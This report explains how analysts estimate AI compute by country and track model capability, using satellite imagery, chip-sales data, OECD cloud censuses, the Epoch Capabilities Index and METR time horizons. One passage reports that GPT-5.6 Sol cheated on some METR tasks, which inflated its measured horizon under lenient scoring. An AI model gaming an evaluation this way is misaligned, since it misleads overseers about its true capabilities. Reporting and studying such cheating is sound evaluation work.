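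Comparing several kinds of evidence is the main protection against such errors. For Stargate Abilene, the Texas site that OpenAI uses, Epoch had six sources for the power of each building, including direct reports and its own models of cooling and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* cites a 2024 argument by the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz that the number, type and power consumption of chips are all difficult to determine from satellite images. The cooling model is a reasonable answer to their point about power, but they are still right about chip type, which Epoch has to get from company statements or sales data.

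The federation's case for satellite images rests more on what they show about construction than on what they show about chips. In October 2024 the Emirati company Khazna announced a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, due to be operational by the third quarter of 2025. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows that the builders had not finished the foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna's April statement also moved the end of the first phase to December 2026. A government that relied on the original announcement would have counted the site as operational more than a year too early.

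Images can also show whether a company is complying with its permits. In April 2025, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, where the authorities had offered permits for 15. After public complaints the company began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12. The evidence on power is weaker. The federation says Epoch's estimates for Colossus, which range from 200 to 500 MW, are consistent with the published 300 MW, but so wide a range would fit many other figures too. The report's author had also worked on Epoch's database, so this is not a fully independent check.

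Missing sites are a larger weakness in Epoch AI's database than errors at individual sites. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that the database included 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The September estimate was 44% with 86 sites, so adding ten sites barely raised the share of a fast-growing total. Coverage is also uneven, so adding up the sites in each country would give a poor comparison of national totals. Epoch mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, has trouble finding those under 100 MW, and depends on permits that many countries do not put online.

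### Following chips from seller to user

The coverage estimate needs a figure for all the AI compute in the world, which Epoch takes from its database of chip sales. Dividing the revenue in sellers' accounts by the average chip price gives an approximate number of chips, which then has to be adjusted for differences in computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the chips it makes with Google, at about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with computing power equivalent to 2 million H100 chips. The number shipped had risen by about 65% in three months, while their combined compute had doubled.

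By the end of 2025, buyers worldwide had acquired AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s (H100e), according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million H100e were running by then if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. But chip makers may record a sale before the cloud company receives the hardware, so the full delay may be longer than CoreWeave's figures suggest.

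Sales figures also have to be divided among the chips' owners. At the end of 2025, Google owned about 5 million H100e, about a quarter of the world total, and Meta owned about 2.3 million. But ownership is a poor guide to who can train a large model, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, from its competitor xAI.

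For this reason, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers had for research, training and running their models in December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 2.5 |
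| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 1.3 |

The intervals are narrowest where there is something physical to count. SpaceXAI had most of its chips at two well-studied sites. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 GW of power at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converted to H100e by assuming a mix of Nvidia chips. Reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year lead to a similar answer. (Neither figure is likely to include the servers on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could add around 25%.)

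Google DeepMind's compute is hard to estimate because it depends on how Google divides its chips internally. Google reports that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers but also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses. DeepMind shares the other half with products such as recommendation systems. Better satellite images would not show how the compute is divided, because the same chips can do all of this work. Only Google knows the split, so a regulator that needed it would have to ask the company.

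The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the world's working compute if installation takes one quarter and 51% if it takes two. Epoch thought in May 2026 that the five probably had less than half, but the share depends a good deal on the installation delay, which nobody has measured well.

These datasets share some inputs, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. Epoch AI's figures for the chips xAI owns come from its study of xAI's data centres, and its figures for Amazon come partly from similar work. To avoid circular reasoning, Epoch uses only the independent parts of the ownership data when it estimates what a data centre contains.

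### What outsiders can learn about China

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells its own count, which is more than 24 GW across over 1,000 facilities, compared with 56 GW in the United States at the end of 2026. Those totals include data centres that store files and run websites, so they do not measure AI compute.

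Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, has a campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, where nearly identical three-storey buildings probably hold very different numbers of AI chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined commercial satellite images of the campus's three zones for Epoch AI and found very few cooling towers in the northern zone. AI servers need more than ten times as much power per rack as typical ones, and therefore more cooling, so the northern buildings probably do not hold many AI chips. Four buildings in the other zones had dense cooling equipment, and Cottier and Bye used the model to estimate their combined IT power capacity at 286 MW.

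To find out which of the four buildings were running, Cottier and Bye looked for signs of activity in satellite images. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, some of the fans have coloured "ghosts", which appear because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, while the blades are turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the first building's operation to June 2025, the second's to May 2026 and the third's to August 2026. The fourth showed no such signs. A local government notice recorded its completion in September, and Epoch allowed three more months for installing servers.

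The cooling could support more chips than the buildings probably contain. Epoch applied a reported rack occupancy rate of about 76% for the Horinger area, which reduces 286 MW to about 216 MW, of which the three working buildings account for 170 MW. Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's sales four months before each building opened to arrive at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Huawei's disclosures imply that a 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, which brings the total to 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

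Horinger's estimated compute is about 7% of Colossus 2's. Even the top of the interval would be only 13%, so the conclusion that Horinger is far behind the largest American site is much more certain than the exact percentage. Part of the gap comes from Horinger's chips, which provide about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2. China's abundant electricity therefore yields less compute than a comparison of power capacity would suggest. Cottier and Bye also searched the major hubs for larger Chinese sites and found only two that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but they could have missed a site elsewhere.

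By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its 910C chips, equivalent to about 690,000 Nvidia H100s (H100e). China also has foreign chips, and the smuggled ones are the hardest part of its total compute to estimate. The maker of a smuggled chip records an ordinary sale to a buyer in another country, so the chip is counted in the world total but in the wrong country. Epoch AI has a database that uses customs and production data to estimate where chips are, but customs records of smuggled chips are unreliable. Satellite images show a data centre regardless of who made its chips, but an analyst who estimates compute from the building's power has to assume which chips are inside. If a 170 MW building held smuggled Nvidia chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2 and the analyst assumed they were Huawei chips, the estimate would be 81,000 H100e instead of about 200,000.

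In principle, analysts could estimate smuggling by comparing the compute that Chinese data centres seem to need with the legal supply of chips, but with intervals as wide as Horinger's, the difference would mostly be noise. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs something like a "know your customer" scheme, requiring sellers to check who their buyers are, partly to learn how buyers get around the controls. It also expresses hope that the American government secretly maintains a credible estimate.

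Smuggling can involve components as well as finished chips. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable HBM as its whole domestic supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. Legal exports could have a larger effect. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, if the United States allowed the export of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

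Future sites are harder to assess because there may be little to photograph. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Epoch's projection for a further building at Horinger implies that each chip is equivalent to about 0.49 of an H100. At that rate, 160,000 chips would come to about 78,000 H100e, nearly as much as Horinger has now, if Huawei can make them. Given the Ajman case, it seems wise to count such plans separately from data centres that are already operating.

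### Is peak speed the right unit?

By this measure, the newer 950DT is a worse chip than the 910C, at 0.49 of an H100 against 0.76. DeepSeek wants the 950DT for inference, which means running finished models to answer users. The company may value qualities that peak speed doesn't measure, and it may also have few alternatives. Nvidia's H200 is a clearer example of what the measure leaves out. It has the same peak speed as an H100 but more and faster memory, which the conversion to H100e doesn't count.

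Chips spend time waiting for memory and for other chips, which lowers utilisation in training. The waits are longer in inference, because a language model writes one token at a time and the chips have to fetch its weights for each one. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites a SemiAnalysis test of the B200, which counts as 2.5 H100e in either of the setups tested. It produced 941 tokens a second in a standard eight-chip server and 4,130 in a rack that links 72 chips.

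In November 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposed an alternative for Epoch AI, the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second. The index is expressed in equivalents of the GB300, a more recent Nvidia product, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026).

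Measured growth in compute depends heavily on the unit. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, applied the index to the chip-sales data and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A government that tracked only H100e would have seriously underestimated how fast the supply of AI labour was growing.

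Still, any measure of inference depends on factors that don't affect peak speed, such as how long users are willing to wait and what software the chips run. According to Nexithon Technologies, a Vera Rubin system, Nvidia's latest, produced about 48,900 tokens a second, or 32 for each user, when it handled 1,536 requests at once. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens a second, but the total fell to 804. On the software side, Wing VC reports that code changes alone made AMD's MI355X chip 19 times faster at running one model between February and May 2026. An index that reflected such gains would show a country's capacity rising even if it had added no chips.

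Tracking memory speed alone would be simpler, but it would not work for some chip designs. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that Groq's chips have no high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They keep data in memory on the chip and move it at 150 terabytes a second, so a tally of HBM bandwidth would count them as zero.

H100e is still the better unit for estimating how large a training run a company could attempt, since training keeps the arithmetic units busier. It is also easy to check, because chip data sheets list the peak speed. However, it probably overstates the usable performance of Chinese chips somewhat. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable and poorly documented, which makes it harder to get near the peak. An inference index is more relevant for estimating how many people or agents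 a country's chips could serve, provided that its publisher states the model, software and response time used. The safest record for a government to keep is the number of chips of each type, because analysts can use it to recalculate the total whenever they improve the unit.

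## Compute by country: the OECD's measure

A government that wants to compare its AI compute with its neighbours' needs a figure measured the same way in every country. The OECD has tried to provide one through the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a website it launched in 2020. The Observatory publishes data on national AI policies, compute and venture capital, and tracks AI incidents reported in the press. Governments are its main audience, but anyone can use it. The OECD runs the site and now does its AI work jointly with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments, according to the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page.

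The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) concluded that no country had sufficient data on its AI compute, or a targeted plan for it. An expert group co-chaired by Jack Clark of Anthropic, an Nvidia vice-president and a British official had set out to help countries work out how much AI compute they have, how much they need and how they compare with others. The group also surveyed 118 people who knew about AI compute. Only 27% said they measured their AI compute capacity, and 31% had no metrics for it. A government therefore could not measure national compute simply by asking organisations for their figures and adding them up.

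### Three meanings of "a country's compute"

Suppose an American cloud company installs 50,000 H100s in a new data centre in Abu Dhabi. An Emirati energy planner would count the chips as the UAE's, because they draw power from its grid. An analyst who counts what each country's companies own would assign them to the United States. Neither count shows whether an Emirati university can use the chips. If the company rents them out by the hour, both that university and one in Portugal can use them, but if it leases the whole data centre to a single AI developer, neither university can.

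The right definition of a country's compute depends on the decision it informs. A regulator would care most about location. Emirati officials, for example, could inspect a data centre in the Emirates or require developers to pass a check before training a model there. But ownership also gives a government some control. The US Cloud Act of 2018 allows American law enforcement to issue warrants for data that American companies hold abroad, as Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins point out in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024). A science ministry would mostly want to know how much compute its researchers can rent, which is the hardest quantity to add up because the same chip is available to researchers in many countries.

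*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) distinguishes the location of the chips, the nationality of the data centre's owner and the nationality of the company that sells the chips. The Abu Dhabi site would still count as American on the third measure if an Emirati company bought it, because its chips come from Nvidia, an American company.

The OECD's measure counts chips that are in a country and that any paying customer can rent, whoever owns them. The imaginary data centre would count towards the UAE's total if the owner rented out its chips by the hour, but not if the owner leased the whole building to one developer.

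### How the OECD counts

Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues set out the method in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (2025), an OECD working paper. The method's unit is the cloud region, a cluster of connected data centres in one area. Customers choose a region when they rent computing power, so cloud companies have to tell them which chips each region offers. Researchers can look this up without asking for confidential data.

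The method starts by choosing nine companies, which together receive more than 70% of the world's spending on public cloud services, according to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*. OODA Loop's *From Cloud to Country* lists them as Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and the smaller European companies OVHcloud, Hetzner and Exoscale. A "public" cloud service is one open to any customer, whether or not a government owns it. The spending includes storage and ordinary computing, so the 70% figure does not measure the share of AI compute that the method covers.

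Researchers then list each company's regions, record which AI chips customers can rent there, and match the regions to countries. Finally, they categorise each country by its best chips. A country may have chips suitable for training advanced models, chips suitable only for running them, or no AI chips for rent at all.

The OECD chose to measure public cloud compute partly because small firms, universities and public agencies can use it, and partly because operators of private clusters and government facilities often publish too little information for their compute to be counted. The OECD says location matters, even though customers can rent chips remotely, because nearby chips respond faster, data centres can bring jobs and investment, and a government can enforce its rules more easily on equipment within its borders.

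### What the counts found

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins piloted this method in October 2023 with a census of the American and Chinese companies, but not the European ones. They looked for five Nvidia chips. They treated the H100 and A100 as suitable for training and the older V100 as better suited to running finished models. Nvidia had designed the other two, the H800 and A800, for the Chinese market under US export rules, and no region offered either. The census left out Google's tensor processing units and other custom chips.

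The six companies had 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, and 101 of the regions offered at least one of the chips. Seventeen countries had training chips, and the paper calls them the "Compute North". Another 13 had only V100s (the "Compute South"), and the rest of the world was a "Compute Desert". These examples come from the census:

| Country | Cloud regions | Regions with AI chips | Best chip | Category |
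|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 22 | H100 | Training |
| China | 36 | 27 | A100 | Training |
| Netherlands | 4 | 2 | H100 | Training |
| Switzerland | 3 | 1 | V100 | Running models |
| Saudi Arabia | 2 | 1 | V100 | Running models |
| UAE | 3 | 0 | None | No AI compute |
| Finland | 1 | 0 | None | No AI compute |

Among OECD members, 13 had training chips, four had only V100s, and more than half had neither. Interviewees thought cloud companies had little reason to spread training chips across countries, because developers can run training jobs in US cloud regions with little loss of performance. Applications such as voice assistants need faster responses, which would explain why V100s were more evenly distributed.

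Hawkins and colleagues later repeated the census with all nine companies. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips. These were in 33 countries, of which 24 had training chips and nine had chips suitable only for running models. The United States had 26 of the regions, China 22 and the European Union 27.

The changes between the two censuses may partly reflect changes in method. The EU's total rose from 11 to 27, but the second census had added three European companies. China's total fell from 27 to 22. In 2023 Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a region with V100s, while the second census found AI chips for rent in only one South American country, Brazil. Adding companies cannot lower a count, so these decreases mean that either the cloud companies had withdrawn chips or the researchers had changed which chips qualified.

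The OECD has since automated the work. Its software queries the cloud companies' programming interfaces and records the chips in each availability zone, which is the smallest location a customer can choose. A region contains one or more zones. The software currently covers Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Exoscale, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, and the OECD plans to add others, including Huawei, CoreWeave and Oracle. The new figures do not continue the old series, because both the unit and the companies have changed. In September 2026, the Observatory's overview page, *AI Compute*, still described the old count of regions.

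The new method sorts chips into four tiers. Tier 1 chips can train, fine-tune and run models, Tier 2 chips can fine-tune and run them, Tier 3 chips can only run them, and Tier 4 chips are unsuitable for AI. The V100 is now in Tier 2, and the list includes custom chips from Google and Amazon. (Google's TPU v3 appears in both Tier 1 and Tier 2, presumably by mistake.) Each zone takes the tier of its best chip, so any zone with a Tier 1 chip is in Tier 1.

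The OECD reports the share of a country's zones in each tier, which can produce odd comparisons. A country whose only zone is in Tier 1 scores 100%, while one with 20 of its 40 zones in Tier 1 scores 50%. If the second country gained ten more zones without AI chips, its score would fall to 40%, even though it would still have 20 Tier 1 zones.

### What the counts leave out

The biggest omission is the number of chips. The measure treats a zone with eight H100s the same as one with eighty thousand. Cloud companies keep the quantities secret, and none of the ten experts interviewed for the 2023 census would or could give a figure. They did say that some regions have so few GPUs that only a limited number of customers can use them at once. The tier also doesn't show how fast the chips are. An A100 and a B200 are both in Tier 1, although the B200 has about eight times the peak speed.

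The OECD had already seen this problem with supercomputers. In November 2022, according to its blueprint, China had 32% of the machines on the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers but only 11% of the list's total performance. The United States had 25% of the machines and 44% of the performance.

The comparison between the same two countries is just as misleading for AI chips. Both are in the top category, and the later census gave the United States only 1.2 times as many AI regions as China. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* adds up the peak 16-bit speed of 482 clusters in an Epoch AI dataset and puts 77.6% of it in the United States and 10.8% in China. Converting to H100-equivalents divides both countries' totals by the same amount, so the United States would have about seven times as many as China. The dataset is incomplete and may well miss more in China, but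 China's true capacity would have to be six times what the dataset records to bring the ratio down to 1.2.

Counting regions also makes compute look more widely spread than it is. The two countries together had 36% of the AI regions in the later census, but the think tank CNAS, in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, puts their share of the computing power needed for the most advanced AI at 90%.

Much of the difference comes from private clusters. The OECD's list does not include SpaceXAI, which owns Colossus 2, or yet include Oracle, which owns the chips at Stargate Abilene. The measure therefore misses about 2.1 million H100e at these two American sites alone. Smuggled chips are likely to be missing too. One interviewee for the 2023 census argued that any chips smuggled into China were probably in private clusters, because a cloud company that openly offered them would risk its legitimate business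 with Nvidia.

Government computers can matter more in a small country. Finland had no AI chips for rent in the 2023 census, but it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs. Each has about 39% of an H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, so LUMI is equivalent to about 4,600 H100s. A Finnish minister who relied on the census would have wrongly concluded that the country had no AI compute.

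The OECD's data also cannot show how busy the chips are, whether the customers are local, or whether they are using the chips for AI. In 2023, Ireland had two cloud regions with A100s and Germany had one, perhaps because some cloud companies use Ireland as a hub. This difference is not evidence that Irish researchers train more models than German researchers do.

The measure is much better suited to the narrower question of whether a customer can rent a given type of chip inside the country. That matters to a hospital that cannot send patient records abroad, for example, or to a regulator deciding whether it could enforce rules at local data centres. A negative result still needs checking, because a smaller local provider might offer suitable chips. To find out how many chips the country has, a government would probably have to ask the owners. Norway already requires data-centre operators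 to register and give basic details of their capacity and workloads, according to Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins.

### From the blueprint to an index

The Tony Blair Institute also tried to fill the gap in data. Its *State of Compute Access 2024* updated a comparison of countries that it first published in 2023. The report found that 60% of installed servers were in Europe and North America, but a count of servers is weak evidence of where AI chips are.

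The OECD intended its cloud data to feed into a broader index of national AI capabilities, and it published *The OECD.AI Index* (2026) on 19 February. The index combines 28 indicators to assess how far OECD members have carried out the organisation's Recommendation on AI, according to the OECD's technical paper. The indicators cover five policy areas: research investment, the conditions for developing AI, regulation, skills and international cooperation. A country's overall score therefore does not measure how much compute it has. The index also leaves out China and the UAE, which are not OECD members.

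The first results covered 2023 and 2024, and an interactive version was still to come in late February 2026, according to Ukraine's National Repository of Academic Texts (NRAT, 2026). Compute data that old can be badly out of date.

The blueprint's first question, how much AI compute a country has, is still unanswered. Officials can use the OECD's cloud data to see which types of chip the listed companies rent out in their country, but not how many. The OECD hopes to add energy consumption and estimates of data-centre capacity, which would bring its measure closer to Epoch AI's.

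## Capability over time: combining benchmark scores

Compute limits what developers can attempt, but governments also need to know what the finished models can do and how fast they are improving. A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over more than a few years. In February 2023, Meta's first Llama models scored between 11% and 54% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. A month later GPT-4 scored 92%, which left later models almost no room to improve. GPT-4 scored only 1% on the OTIS Mock AIME, a harder test made up of competition math problems. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 91% on that test but only 27% on FrontierMath, which is harder still.

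Epoch AI reports that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them. An official who followed only GSM8K would have seen progress stop in 2023, and one who followed only FrontierMath would have seen almost none until the end of 2024. Tracking progress over a longer period requires linking scores on old benchmarks to scores on their successors.

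### How item response theory joins benchmarks

Examiners face the same problem when students sit different papers. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together, so a student who did fairly well on a hard paper can rank above one who did very well on an easy paper. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the method to AI models and treats each benchmark as if it were one question. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

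expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
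| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models with capability near 145 more sharply, but WeirdML is useful over a wider range. That wider range makes WeirdML's capability estimates less precise. Near a score of 50%, an error of five percentage points changes the estimated capability by about 2.5 points on WeirdML but only about 1 point on ARC-AGI.

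The formula also works in reverse, estimating a model's capability from its score. If one model has been tested only on ARC-AGI and scored 72%, its capability is about 150. If another has been tested only on WeirdML and scored 39%, its capability is about 140. This puts the two models on one scale even though they were never tested on the same benchmark.

Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes beforehand, so the calculation estimates them along with the capabilities. This is possible because many models have taken several of the same benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores there would be if every model had taken every benchmark. Google DeepMind paid for the work, and two of the five authors work there. CAISI uses the same kind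 of statistics for its combined scores.

The data don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. For example, adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the original paper's scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65. Ratios between scores are therefore meaningless, and GPT-5's 15% higher score doesn't mean it is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

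### What the margins of error cover

Ho and colleagues found the best-fitting values by least squares, which gives a five-percentage-point error the same weight on every benchmark. For the scores it published in September 2026, Epoch estimated uncertainty by refitting the index to 500 resampled versions of the data. Some of the resulting intervals were lopsided. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, scored 135.2, with a 90% interval from 124.3 to 136.9.

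By late 2026 Epoch had moved to a Bayesian version, which calculates a range of plausible values for each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. A model's published score is the average of its range, and the interval covers the middle 90%. The new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, with less noise when the expected score is near 0% or 100%. If a benchmark's typical error is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, it is 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%.

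The two anchor models have no margin of error because their scores are fixed by definition. Every other interval describes a model's position relative to them. The intervals also depend on the assumptions that the formula is right and that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues found that the second assumption works fairly well, with clear exceptions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. An official who cares mainly about coding should therefore look at coding benchmarks as well as the index.

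### The trend since 2023

Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to the scores of reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, and other models, using only those that had the highest score of their kind when they came out. Reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since the first ones came out in September 2024. Other models improved by 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

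The faster rate helps explain why benchmarks become too easy so quickly. At 14 points a year, the leading models would go from 20% to 80% in about eleven months on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, and in about two and a half years on one as shallow as WeirdML.

These were the top four models in Epoch's data, which included releases up to 13 August 2026, along with the best models from Moonshot and Google:

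| Model | Developer | Released (2026) | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 24 July | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 9 July | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 16 July | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 13 August | 157.1 | 155.2 to 159.6 |

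The first four are too close to rank with confidence. No model broke Fable 5's record in the two months after its release, but gaps of that length also occurred in 2025, so this is weak evidence of a slowdown. If the trend continued, a record-setting model released in early December 2026 would score about 169, with a 90% interval from 165 to 175.

### Can the index detect an acceleration?

If AI systems began to speed up AI research, a government would want to know within months. To test whether their method could give that warning, Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark scores with progress suddenly becoming two, four or eight times faster. They fitted a line with one bend to the estimated capabilities of the leading models, and counted an acceleration as detected if the line was at least twice as steep after the bend.

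With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But it also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, and in up to 54% under the worst conditions. If officials think there is a 10% chance that progress has accelerated, and the test always catches a real acceleration, an alarm would raise that probability to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38), or about 23%. Such an alarm justifies a closer look but not much more, and Ho and colleagues recommend using it that way.

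On data from real models, the line bent in April 2024 and became 1.95 times steeper, just short of the test's threshold. Epoch's April 2026 report, which used more data, found evidence of an acceleration after the launch of reasoning models. The earlier result doesn't quite fit with reasoning models as the cause, because the bend came five months before the first of them.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in a more familiar unit, human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

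The task suite that METR used for most of 2026 has about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the successful times. If there is no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the time instead. METR then fits a curve like the ECI's to each model's results, with human time in place of difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ln horizon − ln task length)))

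Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, though its horizon at 80% reliability was only a little over one hour. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted that the leading horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she considered that forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026), but she noted that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the suite had few tasks long enough to challenge it. METR has since warned that measurements above 16 hours on this suite are unreliable.

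In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Counting them as failures seems more sensible if the aim is to learn whether the model can do the task as set, but a model that cheated might have succeeded without cheating.

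METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original estimate was a doubling every seven months, or a little more than threefold growth a year.

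The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In March, METR (2026) found that the choice of tasks alone could often change a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. Human completion times are also noisy, with 80% of individual attempts falling within about a factor of three of a task's true length.

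METR's time horizon measure is fragile at the top of its range. In one check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, and the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though its results had improved. The few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently, so it stayed above 50% for longer. Without them, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% sooner.

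*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Systematic errors in those times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the true times were all twice as long, for example, every horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR had used faster people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not check whether it had.

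Doubling the time a task takes humans may also not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated how difficulty varies with human time, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that it barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

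### Several curves fit the same data

Forecasts depend on the shape of the curve as well as on its recent slope. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis from 2026, applied a fuller version of item response theory to METR's results and compared four shapes. In the simplest, ability rises in a straight line, which means that the time horizon grows exponentially. In two others growth gets faster over time, and in the last it levels off. All four fit the data about equally well, but they lead to very different forecasts:

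| Growth in ability | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The 125-year threshold comes from forecasters who associate it with fully automated coding. The dates are averages with wide intervals. For the straight line, the 95% interval for reaching 125 years runs from June 2031 to October 2033.

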